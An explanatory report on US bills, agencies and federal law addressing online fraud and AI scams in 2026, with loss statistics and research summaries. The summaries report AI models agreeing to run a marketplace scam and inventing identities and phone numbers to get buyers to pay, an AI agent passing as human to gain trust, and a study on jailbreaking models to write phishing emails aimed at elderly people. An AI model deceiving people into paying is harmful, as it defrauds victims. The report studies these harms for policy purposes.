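# US legislation against online fraud and AI scams in 2026

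## The October 2026 report and how a bill becomes law

Online fraud is the use of deception over the internet or telephone to obtain money or personal data. A scam is online fraud in which the offender persuades the victim to hand over the money. In an AI scam, the offender uses artificial intelligence to write the messages, hold the conversation, or imitate a real person's voice, face or documents. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, takes complaints and sues offenders. The FBI investigates the larger cases, and state and local police handle the rest. During 2026, members of Congress introduced bills to change what these agencies and private companies can or must do about such crimes.

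In October 2026 Politico reported, citing documents, that Congress had prepared a bill to combat online fraud, including fraud committed with AI. The bill's number, sponsors and text are unknown, so it is unclear whether the report concerned a new draft or a bill already before Congress.

Several bills from 2026 would fit so short a description. The AI Fraud Accountability Act would make it a crime to use realistic digital impersonations for fraud, according to an endorsement in the Office of Rep. Buchanan's *The AI Fraud Accountability Act Makes Clear That If You Use AI*. The Safeguarding Consumers from Advertising Misconduct (SCAM) Act concerns scam advertisements on online platforms. About a week before October 7, Representative Jefferson Shreve and a colleague unveiled a bill to ban SIM boxes, devices that make calls from overseas look local, according to PYMNTS's *Congress Wants to Unplug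 the Scam Call Factory* (2026). In November, Senator Katie Britt put forward a bill for a national office against financial fraud, described in Schoeff's *Britt bill would launch national office to combat financial fraud* (2026). Any of these could have been written by October, but no source connects any of them to the Politico report, and with so many fraud bills that year, a similar subject is weak evidence of a link.

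One proposal from the same month is easier to rule out because it concerns fraud against federal benefits programs, usually committed by filing false claims for payment. On October 6, Talcott (2026) reported in *Trump administration presses Congress for anti-fraud legislation*, published by the news outlet Semafor, that the administration had sent Congress its own text, which would impose mandatory minimum sentences, terms below which a judge may not go, for this kind of fraud. A gang that files benefit claims online under stolen names commits both benefits fraud and online fraud. But the proposal has no bearing on a retiree who wires savings to a false investment adviser, because no benefits program has lost anything.

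### The main kinds of online scam

In an impersonation scam, the offender poses as somebody the victim already trusts or fears, such as a bank's security department, a tax office, a grandchild in trouble or a firm that is owed money. The offender nearly always gives the victim a reason to hurry and a reason to tell no one. Organizations fall for these scams too. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) reports that the Pine Bluff School District in Arkansas sent $3.2 million to scammers posing as a contractor. AI affects this kind of scam most directly, through voice clones, which are synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person, and deepfakes, which are AI-made videos, images or recordings that show a person doing or saying something they did not.

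An investment scam takes longer. The victim sees an advertisement or gets a message from a stranger, and learns of a trading site with unusually good returns. The site is fake, and the offenders who control it can display any profit they like. They often let the victim withdraw a small sum early on to build trust, and the victim then deposits larger sums. When the victim tries to take the money out, the offenders demand a "tax" or a "fee" first, and the victim may pay that too.

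In a romance scam, the offender wins the victim's affection by message over weeks or months, using a false name and somebody else's photographs, and then claims to need money for a medical bill, a plane ticket or a customs charge. In the scheme that investigators call pig butchering, the offender uses a romance or friendship to lead the victim into a false investment. The name refers to fattening an animal before slaughter. Such cases are hard to categorize, and two agencies may well count the same loss under different headings.

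The fake shop is the simplest of these schemes. It takes payment, usually in small amounts from many buyers, for goods that do not exist or that it never ships. PYMNTS, drawing on the trade outlet Financial Regulation News, lists advertisements for nonexistent products alongside fake giveaways, fraudulent animal sales, health scams, impersonation of government agencies, and more advanced impersonations that use AI-cloned voices and stolen images.

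These differences matter for legislation because each scheme relies on different services. A fake shop needs advertising, so a rule for platforms that sell advertisements could deprive it of customers. That rule would have little effect on a caller with a list of telephone numbers. The caller needs access to a telephone network, which a ban on SIM boxes is meant to restrict. An investment scam may begin with an advertisement on one company's platform, move to another company's messaging service, and end in a transfer from a bank to a cryptocurrency exchange. Each company sees only part of the crime and can argue, with some justification, that another was better placed to stop it.

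### Authorized and unauthorized payments

Much of the argument over who should bear the loss depends on how the money left the victim's account. The House Financial Services Committee uses "fraud" only when criminals take money without the victim's consent, not when they induce the victim to hand it over. Other writers, and the titles of most of the bills, use "fraud" for both. The terms "authorized" and "unauthorized" avoid that confusion. A victim personally makes an authorized payment because of a deception, whereas a thief makes an unauthorized payment without the victim's consent.

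Suppose two customers of the same bank each lose $5,000. A thief steals the first customer's password, logs in and transfers the money. A man claiming to work for the bank calls the second customer, says the account is under attack, and persuades the customer to move the money to a "safe" account that he has set up. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits the first customer's loss because the electronic transfer was unauthorized, provided that the customer reports it in time. The Act gives no comparable protection to the second customer, who sent the money personally.

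Two victims of nearly the same phone call can have different rights, depending on whether the customer or the caller initiated the transfer. If the caller had instead persuaded the second customer to read out a login code and had then made the transfer himself, the payment would normally count as unauthorized. Under the official commentary on the federal rules, a transfer is unauthorized when the person who made it got the means of access from the consumer by fraud.

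Banks have a reasonable case for the current line. The customer gave a valid instruction, the bank could not hear the phone call, and a general right to refunds would invite some false claims and perhaps some carelessness. But a bank can often see things the customer cannot, such as that the receiving account is a week old or that the customer has never sent that much to a stranger. The strength of this counterargument depends on how often such signs would identify a scam without stopping many honest payments.

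A victim's chance of recovering money also depends on the payment method. A purchase from a fake shop is an authorized payment, but a buyer who used a credit card can usually dispute the charge if the goods never arrive. Bank transfers and cryptocurrency payments are harder to recover, so scammers have good reason to steer victims toward them.

### From draft to law

A "prepared" bill is only a draft, however polished, until a member of Congress introduces it. "Prepared" is not a stage in American lawmaking. Congressional staff normally write the draft with the chamber's own legislative attorneys, and sponsors often circulate it as a "discussion draft" so that agencies, companies and advocacy groups can object early. Drafts change a good deal at this point, and many go no further. Anyone may write one. The administration did so for its benefits-fraud proposal, but the president cannot introduce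 a bill, so the text has no formal standing until a senator or representative introduces it.

A member introduces a bill simply by filing its text, and the clerks give it a number, with the prefix H.R. in the House and S. in the Senate. The first page of U.S. Congress' *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026* (2026) shows what happens next. Senator Tim Sheehy, a Republican, introduced the bill as S. 3982 on March 4, 2026, for himself and Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat. The Senate read it twice, a formality, and referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The House received a companion bill, meaning one with the same or nearly the same text, as H.R. 7786 on the same day. Companion bills save time if both chambers are willing to act, but they do not count as approval by either chamber.

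A bill can run into trouble as early as its referral to committee. The House sent H.R. 7786 to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and also to the committees on the Judiciary, on Science, Space, and Technology, and on Foreign Affairs, according to Congress Docket's *AI Fraud Accountability Act* (2026), an unofficial tracker. AI fraud falls under the jurisdiction of all four, and a dispute in any one can delay the bill. The tracker divides the path from introduction to signature into seven steps and placed H.R. 7786 at the second, with no action after the day it was introduced.

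Most bills end in committee. Committees don't have to act on a bill, and the chair largely decides which ones get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it. A bill approved at markup is not yet law, though headlines saying that it "advances" can suggest otherwise. According to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Advances Bills to Mitigate AI-Driven Financial Fraud* (2026), the House Financial Services Committee approved a handful of bipartisan measures against financial fraud on May 13, 2026 and sent them to the House floor. One of them, H.R. 2152, would direct federal agencies to write a strategy on the risks of AI-powered fraud in financial institutions. After the vote, it still needed a place on the House calendar, which the majority's leaders control.

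The House can pass an uncontroversial bill through a shorter procedure called suspension of the rules, which limits debate, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. Other bills need only a simple majority, but the House usually has to adopt a separate resolution first to set the terms of debate. The House has passed some fraud bills, including the Guarding Unprotected Aging Retirees from Deception (GUARD) Act, which Reddick (2026), in *House passes bill to equip local law enforcement with scam-fighting tools*, reported that it passed on September 15, 2026. The bill would let police spend existing federal grants on investigating financial fraud.

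The Senate is slower by design. Its quickest procedure is unanimous consent, under which a bill passes without a recorded vote if no senator objects. If one does, the bill's supporters must ask the majority leader for floor time, which is scarce, and they need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate if opponents prolong it. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Fraud bills tend to attract sponsors from both parties, but a single senator can still block this quick route because of one clause, or to gain leverage over an unrelated matter.

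Both chambers must also pass exactly the same text. If the Senate changes a House bill, the House must accept the changes, or the two must settle their differences and vote again. The bill then goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A signed bill may still have little immediate effect. H.R. 2152, for example, would at first produce only a strategy document. A bill that gives an agency a new duty will often require the agency to write rules and Congress to provide the funding.

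In the previous Congress (2023 and 2024), fewer than 3% of bills became law in their own right. A bill's chances are somewhat better than that figure suggests, because leaders often fold small bills into a large one that has to pass, such as the annual defense or spending bill. A fraud bill with modest costs and supporters in both parties is well suited to this. But it makes a proposal harder to follow, because its text can become law under another bill's number while trackers still list the original as stuck in committee.

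A bill that was only "prepared" in October 2026 also had little time left to pass. Each Congress lasts two years, and the current one, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027. Members spend much of October in an election year campaigning at home, which left mainly the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress. A bill that has not become law by the end of a Congress expires, even if one chamber has passed it. Its sponsors may reintroduce the same text in January, but the bill gets a new number and starts over at referral.

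## How much Americans lose to online fraud and what AI adds

Victims of online crime reported $20.877 billion in losses for 2025 to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the first annual total above $20 billion. IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints that year, and losses rose 26% from 2024, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

The FBI attributes $17.7 billion of those losses, or about 85%, to fraud committed through the internet or other technology. The rest includes money taken by hackers and extortionists. Investment scams cost victims $8.6 billion, most of it in cryptocurrency schemes. Business email compromise, in which an offender takes over or imitates a company's email account to redirect a payment, cost $3 billion. Fake technical support cost $2.1 billion, and romance scams cost $929 million.

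The most common complaint was phishing, in which deceptive messages ask for passwords or other personal data. IC3 received 191,561 phishing complaints, but they accounted for only $216 million in losses, or about $1,100 each, compared with more than $118,000 for the average investment complaint. A law that sharply cut the number of scam messages might therefore do little to reduce the total if it mostly stopped messages that lead to small losses.

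The FTC tracks reported losses separately in its Consumer Sentinel Network database. Consumers reported losing a record $15.9 billion in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The database draws on nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, companies and consumer groups. IC3 contributes part of its data, so adding the two totals counts some losses twice.

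Lois Greisman, an FTC official, told Congress's Joint Economic Committee that reported fraud losses had grown by nearly 430% since 2020, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. She attributed the growth largely to a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more.

Many of the people with very large losses are older. People aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion of IC3's total losses for 2025, an average of $38,500 per complaint. But older people do not seem to fall for scams more often. In the 2024 data in the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), they reported losing money at a lower rate than younger adults, and about 74% of their fraud reports involved no loss. When they did lose money, they lost more, with a median loss of $900 for people aged 60 and over and $1,650 for those aged 80 and over. Losses above $100,000 made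 up 5% of older adults' loss reports and 68% of the money they reported losing.

The same data suggest which kinds of companies scammers use to reach victims and collect their money. Older adults as a group lost the most to scams that began on social media, but people aged 80 and over lost the most to scams that began with a phone call. Bank transfers and cryptocurrency accounted for the largest losses by payment method.

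### From reported to estimated losses

Most fraud victims never report their losses to an agency, so the FTC estimates total consumer losses, including unreported ones. Its estimates for 2024 range from $31.3 billion to $195.9 billion. Greisman also gave Congress the high estimate, which news reports mention more often than the low one.

Both estimates start from the roughly $12.7 billion that people reported losing in 2024 and divide it by the share of victims who report. The shares come from a 2020 paper by Devesh Raval, an FTC economist. He used records naming the affected customers in nine FTC cases against companies, and checked how many of those customers had complained to the FTC or to an organization that shares data with it. The share was 2.0% in cases where the average loss was under $1,000 and 6.7% in cases where it was over $1,000.

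Each reported dollar represents $50 lost at a reporting rate of 2.0%, and about $15 at a rate of 6.7%. The high estimate applies the 6.7% rate to all losses of $1,000 or more. The low estimate applies it only to losses from $1,000 to $10,000 and assumes that everyone who lost more filed a report.

| Size of loss | Reported for 2024 | High estimate (assumed reporting rate) | Low estimate (assumed reporting rate) |
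|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | $7.7 billion (2.0%) | $7.7 billion (2.0%) |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | $11.8 billion (6.7%) | $11.8 billion (6.7%) |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | about $176 billion (6.7%) | $11.8 billion (100%) |
| Total | about $12.7 billion | $195.9 billion | $31.3 billion |

*The totals are the FTC's. The rows apply its method to its rounded inputs, so the high column falls slightly short of its total.*

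Losses under $10,000 contribute the same $19.5 billion to both estimates. The gap of about $165 billion comes entirely from the assumption about people who lost $10,000 or more. The FTC has almost no evidence about this group, and none of Raval's nine cases had an average loss that high. The group makes up 13% of people who reported a loss but accounts for 93% of the reported dollars.

Neither assumption is believable for this group. Somebody who has lost a retirement account has more reason to file a report than somebody who has lost $1,500, so 6.7% is probably too low. 100% is certainly too high, since some victims of romance and investment scams are too ashamed to tell anyone. The FTC calls the low estimate "very conservative". If one in four of these victims reported, the same arithmetic would give a total of about $67 billion, or about $43 billion if half did. The total falls quickly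 as the rate rises above 6.7%, but these figures are only illustrations because nobody has measured the rate.

The FTC's estimates of older adults' losses range from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion. Even the low figure is large, so the case for legislation hardly depends on which estimate is closer to the truth. The difference matters more when judging a particular bill, because a measure that saved $1 billion a year would remove about 3% of losses under the low overall estimate and 0.5% under the high one.

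### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) labels a complaint "AI related" if it mentions artificial intelligence. For 2025, it counted 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million. That is 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. The FBI's tables don't include these figures for 2023 or 2024, so they don't yet show a trend.

Investment scams made up $632 million of the $893 million. Business email compromise involving AI accounted for $30 million, about 1% of all losses to that crime, and romance scams involving AI accounted for $19 million, about 2%. Victims reported just over $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, in which the caller poses as a relative in trouble and may use a voice clone. The figures for each crime may be somewhat low, because the FBI's breakdown covers only about 13,500 of the labeled complaints and $799 million of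 the losses. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the labeled complaints but reported $352 million of the losses, or about $112,000 per complaint.

The AI label depends on what the victim noticed and chose to write down. A woman who spent two months messaging a chatbot she believed was an engineer on an oil rig will not mention AI in her complaint. Conversely, someone reporting a fake fund that promised profits from an AI trading program will mention AI, even if a person with a script ran the whole scheme. The undercount is probably much larger than the overcount, but nobody has measured either.

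The FBI thinks the gap between $632 million and the more than $8 billion that people lost to investment scams overall shows that many victims do not realize how far AI was involved. That may well be true, but the gap cannot show it, because it would be the same if the remaining scams had used no AI.

Losses reported to IC3 grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022. OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022, so something other than chatbots must have driven that growth. Cryptocurrency is an obvious candidate, since complaints that mention it accounted for $11.4 billion of the losses in 2025. Growth slowed to 21% in 2023, then rose to 33% in 2024 and was 26% in 2025. In dollars, however, the increases in 2024 and 2025 were the largest on record, at more than $4 billion each. AI could have contributed a lot or very little to those two increases, and the complaint data are consistent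 with both possibilities.

### What AI changes at each stage of a scam

The best evidence of how offenders use AI comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a study based on interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Criminal groups use these guarded sites to run romance and investment scams at scale. Most of the 115 low-level workers interviewed were survivors of human trafficking whom the groups had forced to take part. From late 2024 the interviews also covered AI, and all 34 people interviewed from then on described using ChatGPT in their daily work. That unanimity is striking for these compounds, but the study recruited interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so it does not show what share of scammers in general use ChatGPT.

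A scam of this kind starts with workers sending large numbers of opening messages, such as a text that seems meant for somebody else, and dropping the people who have little money or seem too suspicious. AI helps them reach more potential victims, mainly through translation. Interviewees described using it to write to victims in Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese, French and other languages they did not speak. Fewer, under 35%, described trials in which AI wrote many versions of the opening message. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, point out that many filters work by recognizing text from known scams, so they lose their value if no two messages are alike.

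Many scammers used to give themselves away in their first message through poor spelling or a tone that was wrong for a bank. AI removes those signs. Workers in the compounds routinely had ChatGPT rewrite their rough drafts in the style of, for example, a wealthy professional. Older consumer guides often advise readers to watch for bad grammar, but that advice is much less useful than it was.

Building trust takes most of the labor. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on first contact and the weeks of friendly conversation that follow. Workers there had scripts, and AI now drafts replies to fit what the victim has just written. Some compounds were testing setups in which one worker uses AI-written answers to handle many victims at once. The FBI says investment scammers similarly use AI to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each victim.

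Gressel and colleagues describe 87% of scam labor as readily open to automation, but the figure comes from a single operation, and they heard of no group that had completely automated the trust-building stage. Insiders said cost was the main obstacle. In 2025 forced labor was still cheaper than paying for AI by the message. The researchers expected falling prices and police raids to change that, since software doesn't need dormitories that police can raid.

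AI also lets scammers fake faces and voices, which a script cannot do. Interviewees described brief video calls in which AI replaced a worker's face with that of the invented lover to "prove" that the person existed. The FBI describes fake endorsements by celebrities and executives in investment scams, and job applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews, usually to gain access to a company's network. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) cites a 2024 case in which a finance worker paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of a chief financial officer.

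AI has changed the payment stage of scams least. Once a victim trusts them, workers in the compounds hand the victim over to senior specialists, who run the fake trading site, answer the victim's doubts and move the money. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that this step is too important to leave to a machine, since one mistake can waste weeks of work. The money still has to pass through a bank, a card network or a cryptocurrency exchange, whether a person or AI wrote the messages. This is an argument for rules aimed at payments, which can be applied without determining whether AI was involved.

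### Experiments with phishing emails and voice clones

Experiments can measure AI's effect on a person directly, because the researcher knows which messages or voices came from AI even when the participant does not. They cannot show how often criminals use the same methods or how much money they make from them. Ethics rules also keep researchers from stealing from participants, so each experiment replaces the theft with something harmless, and how well the results apply to real fraud depends heavily on how closely the substitute resembles theft.

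Heiding and Lermen counted a phishing email as successful if the recipient clicked a link in it. They recruited 108 older volunteers through a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, and sent each of them one to three phishing emails that AI models had written. Twelve of the 268 emails got a click, each from a different person, or 11% of the volunteers. With so few clicks, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. Participants who clicked landed on a page that explained the study.

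The researchers sent no human-written emails, so the experiment cannot show that AI writes more effective phishing emails than human scammers do. It does show that AI-written emails deceive some older readers, and each additional email costs the sender almost nothing. A click is only the first step toward losing money. However, the volunteers knew they were in a study about email and received their messages within a few days, which may have made them more cautious. One volunteer who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

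Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month, and tested 604 listeners in two groups. In the first group, 304 people heard two recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener answered "same person" about 80% of the time. Listeners gave that answer only about 11% of the time when the recordings came from two different people with similar voices.

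The other 300 listeners heard one recording at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. About a fifth of them did no better than chance on the clones. Listeners therefore usually mistake a clone for the person it imitates, and they still miss about four in ten clones when they know that some of the voices are fake.

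The recordings averaged about five seconds, which probably made the task harder. Accuracy was higher with longer clips and with unscripted speech. In a small follow-up with 30 new listeners, median accuracy rose from 57% for scripted clips to 77% for unscripted ones. The researchers suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions. A frightened grandparent is in a worse position than a listener in a quiet experiment, but the listeners were judging strangers, and knowing the grandchild's voice may help. The experiment did not test either effect.

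Later experiments give little reason to expect people to get better at detecting cloned voices. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that listeners consistently tended to label clones as human, although the clones did not sound more human than real voices overall. Short training may not help either. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief practice changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not make them better at telling AI and human voices apart.

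AI can now also hold the conversation in a scam call. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes earlier work by Figueiredo and colleagues, who connected a language model to synthetic speech and a telephone line. In controlled experiments, their automated caller obtained sensitive information at substantial rates.

### Experiments with trust and money

Gressel and colleagues compared how well AI and people gain trust over time by having participants chat on WhatsApp for a week. Each participant chatted for at least 15 minutes a day with two partners, believing both were human. One was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that imitated human habits such as typing errors and delayed replies. Both partners followed a plan based on real scam playbooks but kept the relationship to friendship.

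On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app that stood in for the fake investment platform. When the AI asked, 46% of participants installed it, compared with 18% when the human asked. The AI also scored higher on overall trust, and participants sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Several praised it as a good listener, and one found the conversations "almost addictive".

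These percentages come from 22 people, so the difference is between about ten participants and four. Ten others withdrew before the end. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity app for the AI and a puzzle game for the human, and some participants may have preferred one app to the other. The human partners had no experience as professional scammers, and the researchers consider their result a conservative estimate of what a real syndicate could achieve. The size of the AI's lead is therefore very uncertain. There is better support for the finding that an AI agent could pass as a friend for a week and then use the friendship to get a favor, with a model much weaker than those on sale in late 2026.

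The same researchers ran content filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta over 250 artificial conversations that imitated the early stages of a romance scam, and the filters correctly flagged none. Meta's filter did catch 97.6% of the conversations that imitated a tax scam, which contain threats and urgent demands. Friendly talk, such as asking about someone's day, contains nothing for such a filter to detect.

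*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in persuading people to give away money, though to a legitimate charity. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Beforehand, they had a text conversation, typically about ten minutes long, with one of three partners. Of the participants, 1,528 talked with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to persuade them to donate. Another 1,019 talked with one of 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for the same charity for years. The remaining 341 chatted with an AI about something neutral. Participants did not learn whether their partner was human.

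Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the share of the bonus that participants donated by 6.6 percentage points, or about 7 pence per person. The AI raised it by 21.3 points, more than three times as much. This study provides far stronger evidence than the WhatsApp study because it had a large sample, compared the AI with professionals, and measured a choice that cost participants money.

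It is unclear how far this result applies to scams. People part more easily with a pound a researcher has just given them than with their savings, and Save the Children is a real charity that most participants would have known. The canvassers had to type every message, whereas scam workers paste from scripts. The effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable influence on what they gave. That would not matter to an offender who needs a single payment, but an investment scam has to keep its victim involved for months, with repeated contact that the experiment did not include.

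Their related experiments on political opinions help explain the AI's advantage. The AI wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while champion debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Once the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it no longer outperformed debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and it made little difference whether the claims were true. Participants were hardly more likely to feel that a partner had lied when more of the partner's claims were false. Scammers would gain more from this than honest persuaders because they can invent as many claims as they like.

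An offender must still find an AI model that will cooperate. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested ten models on a common marketplace scam, in which a seller offers a free item, collects a delivery fee and never sends anything. The test used plain instructions, with no tricks to get around the models' safeguards, and covered 1,200 conversations with four types of buyer. The models ran the scam. In 472 conversations, the selling model's reasoning or messages identified the setup as a scam, and the buyer did not pay in 339 of those. The most guarded type of buyer could stop the scam, but some models got past even this buyer by inventing an identity. One model, Kimi, made up a phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16.

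The buyers in this test were also AI models, so the results measure willingness to run a scam, not the harm to people. But they matter because a scam that brings in a few dollars per victim is worth running only on a large scale, which used to mean paying many people to talk to victims. If AI removes that expense, which has protected the public until now, small scams should multiply first. By Raval's figures, people report only about 2% of losses under $1,000, and such losses make up barely 1% of the dollars in the FTC's data. A large increase in small AI scams could therefore go on for some time before it showed in the official totals.

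## Federal law on fraud before the current bills

A scam is already a federal crime, whether or not the offender uses AI. Prosecutors rely mainly on the wire fraud statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1343. They must prove that the defendant intended to defraud, took part in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, and used an electronic communication that crossed a state or national border to carry out the scheme. The deception must be material, meaning that it could influence the victim's decision. The scheme does not have to succeed, and prosecutors can charge each call or message as a separate count.

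The U.S. Code's *Fraud by wire, radio, or television* covers "writings, signs, signals, pictures, or sounds", which include chatbot messages, deepfake videos, and voice clones. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. It rises to 30 years, with a fine of up to $1 million, if the fraud affects a financial institution or involves federal disaster benefits, according to PolicyRisk's *Fraud by Wire, Radio, or Television*. Draining a customer's account does not automatically trigger the higher maximum, because the customer, not the bank, usually bears the loss from an authorized payment.

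In 1994, Congress increased the maximum prison sentences for telemarketing fraud by up to five years, or up to ten if the offender targeted people over 55 or had at least ten victims over that age, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Telemarketing Fraud*. Courts must also order the offender to repay the victims. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced penalties* now covers email marketing too. A wire fraud conviction for a telephone scam aimed at older people can therefore already carry up to 30 years in prison.

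The Congressional Research Service's *Mail and Wire Fraud* (2019) calls the mail and wire fraud statutes "exceptionally broad", so the new AI offenses in some pending bills would rarely criminalize anything that is now legal. They could lengthen sentences or make cases easier to prove, but neither would help much against an unidentified offender in a guarded compound in Myanmar.

### The FTC and its impersonation rule

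The FTC cannot bring criminal charges. Its main power comes from section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision, which is true of nearly every scam.

Recovering victims' money under section 5 alone is slow. For decades the FTC asked federal courts to order refunds directly, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court ruled that the provision the agency relied on did not allow this. Now the FTC usually has to win an administrative case before it can ask a court for refunds. But if the offender has broken a specific FTC rule, the agency can go straight to court for refunds and for civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

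This is the main reason for the FTC's impersonation rule, which took effect on April 1, 2024. The agency wanted a "shorter, faster and more efficient path" to recovering money, according to its explanation of the rule, quoted by the legal publishing site JD Supra. Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Highlights its Work Enforcing the (Relatively New) Impersonation Rule* explains that the rule bars people from falsely posing as a government body or business, or falsely claiming a connection with one.

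Newsroom America reported that by late October 2026, the FTC had taken down 19 websites that impersonated the agency and had won more than $80 million for consumers since the rule took effect. That is roughly 0.3% of the $28.6 billion or so that consumers reported losing to all kinds of fraud in 2024 and 2025 together. The percentage somewhat understates the rule's effect, because the losses include scams the rule doesn't cover. But a faster route to court helps only when the FTC can find a defendant who still has the money.

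### The proposal to cover individuals and suppliers

The rule does not cover a caller who poses as a grandchild. On March 1, 2024, the day it published the rule, the FTC proposed two additions in its *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024). One would ban the impersonation of individuals. The other would make companies liable for supplying goods or services if they knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use them for illegal impersonation. In the FTC's announcement, Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, cited voice cloning as a reason for the expansion.

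The first addition met little resistance. The software industry association SIIA and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in AI companies, supported it. But they and four other technology groups contested the second, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). Some of the groups argued that suppliers would have to police their customers, at a cost the FTC had ignored, and that companies would hold back useful products that a criminal might misuse. They objected particularly to the words "reason to know", under which a company could be liable for a fraud it had not noticed.

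The FTC had written in its proposal that section 5 already prohibited both kinds of conduct, so the amendments would not change what was legal. Andreessen Horowitz disputed this, and the FTC's position is doubtful for suppliers. The Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, pointed out that a supplier is liable under section 5 only if it passes on a false or misleading claim. It argued that none of the practices reported to the FTC did so. When someone uses a voice-cloning service for fraud, for example, the false claim comes from the customer. If the institute was right about the existing law, the proposal would have extended it considerably.

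In December 2024, the FTC decided not to proceed with the supplier provision "at this time" and did not respond to the groups' objections. According to the law firm Crowell, the agency held a hearing on the proposed ban on impersonating individuals on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration. The FTC's 2026 agenda still lists the impersonation rule as a current rulemaking, but the agency does not appear to have issued a final ban.

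The FTC has since turned to advertising platforms. In August 2026 its chair, Andrew Ferguson, warned that social media companies could face lawsuits and penalties for "burying their head in the sand" about fraudulent advertisers (Miller, 2026). On September 24 the FTC (2026) asked for public comment on changing the rule to address platforms' role in impersonation scams. The agency is concerned about ad optimization, in which a platform's software decides which users see an advertisement, usually by predicting who will respond. In the notice, the FTC objected that platforms profit from this service "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate" (quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads*, 2026).

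The announcement contained no specific changes to the rule, and the FTC might take other action instead, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule* (2026). A final rule is probably years away, because the original took about 26 months to go from the same preliminary step, an advance notice in December 2021, to publication in March 2024. At that pace, a rule on platforms would be published around the end of 2028, and opponents could then challenge it in court.

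### AI voices in robocalls

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, acted more quickly by applying an existing law to AI voices instead of writing a new rule. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". On February 8, 2024, the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are artificial under that law. The ruling names voice cloning specifically, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024).

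Under the ruling, a caller may use an AI voice on the telephone with the prior express consent of the person called, and the law exempts some calls, including those made in an emergency, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FCC rules that consent is required for AI-generated voices in outbound calls* (2024). For example, a pharmacy could use an AI voice for reminders that its customers had agreed to receive. A scammer with a cloned voice has no such consent, so the call is illegal whether or not anyone proves fraud.

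The ruling also affects private lawsuits. A person who receives an illegal call can sue for the actual loss or $500, whichever is greater, and a judge can triple the amount if the caller broke the law knowingly. This right to sue is more useful against a company with an office and a bank account than against a scam gang.

The ruling appears to remain in force. Plainstamp, a database of compliance rules, listed it as current in May 2026. But its authority is somewhat weaker than in 2024, because the Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) that trial judges in civil cases need not follow the FCC's interpretation of this law. A judge could now decide that a cloned voice is not "artificial", though that seems unlikely given the word's ordinary meaning.

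### Section 230 and paid advertisements

If a scammer is out of reach, a victim may want to sue the platform that carried the scammer's advertisement. Section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1996, blocks many such suits because it bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. A social network is therefore generally not liable for a defamatory letter that a user posts, although a newspaper can be liable for printing the same letter.

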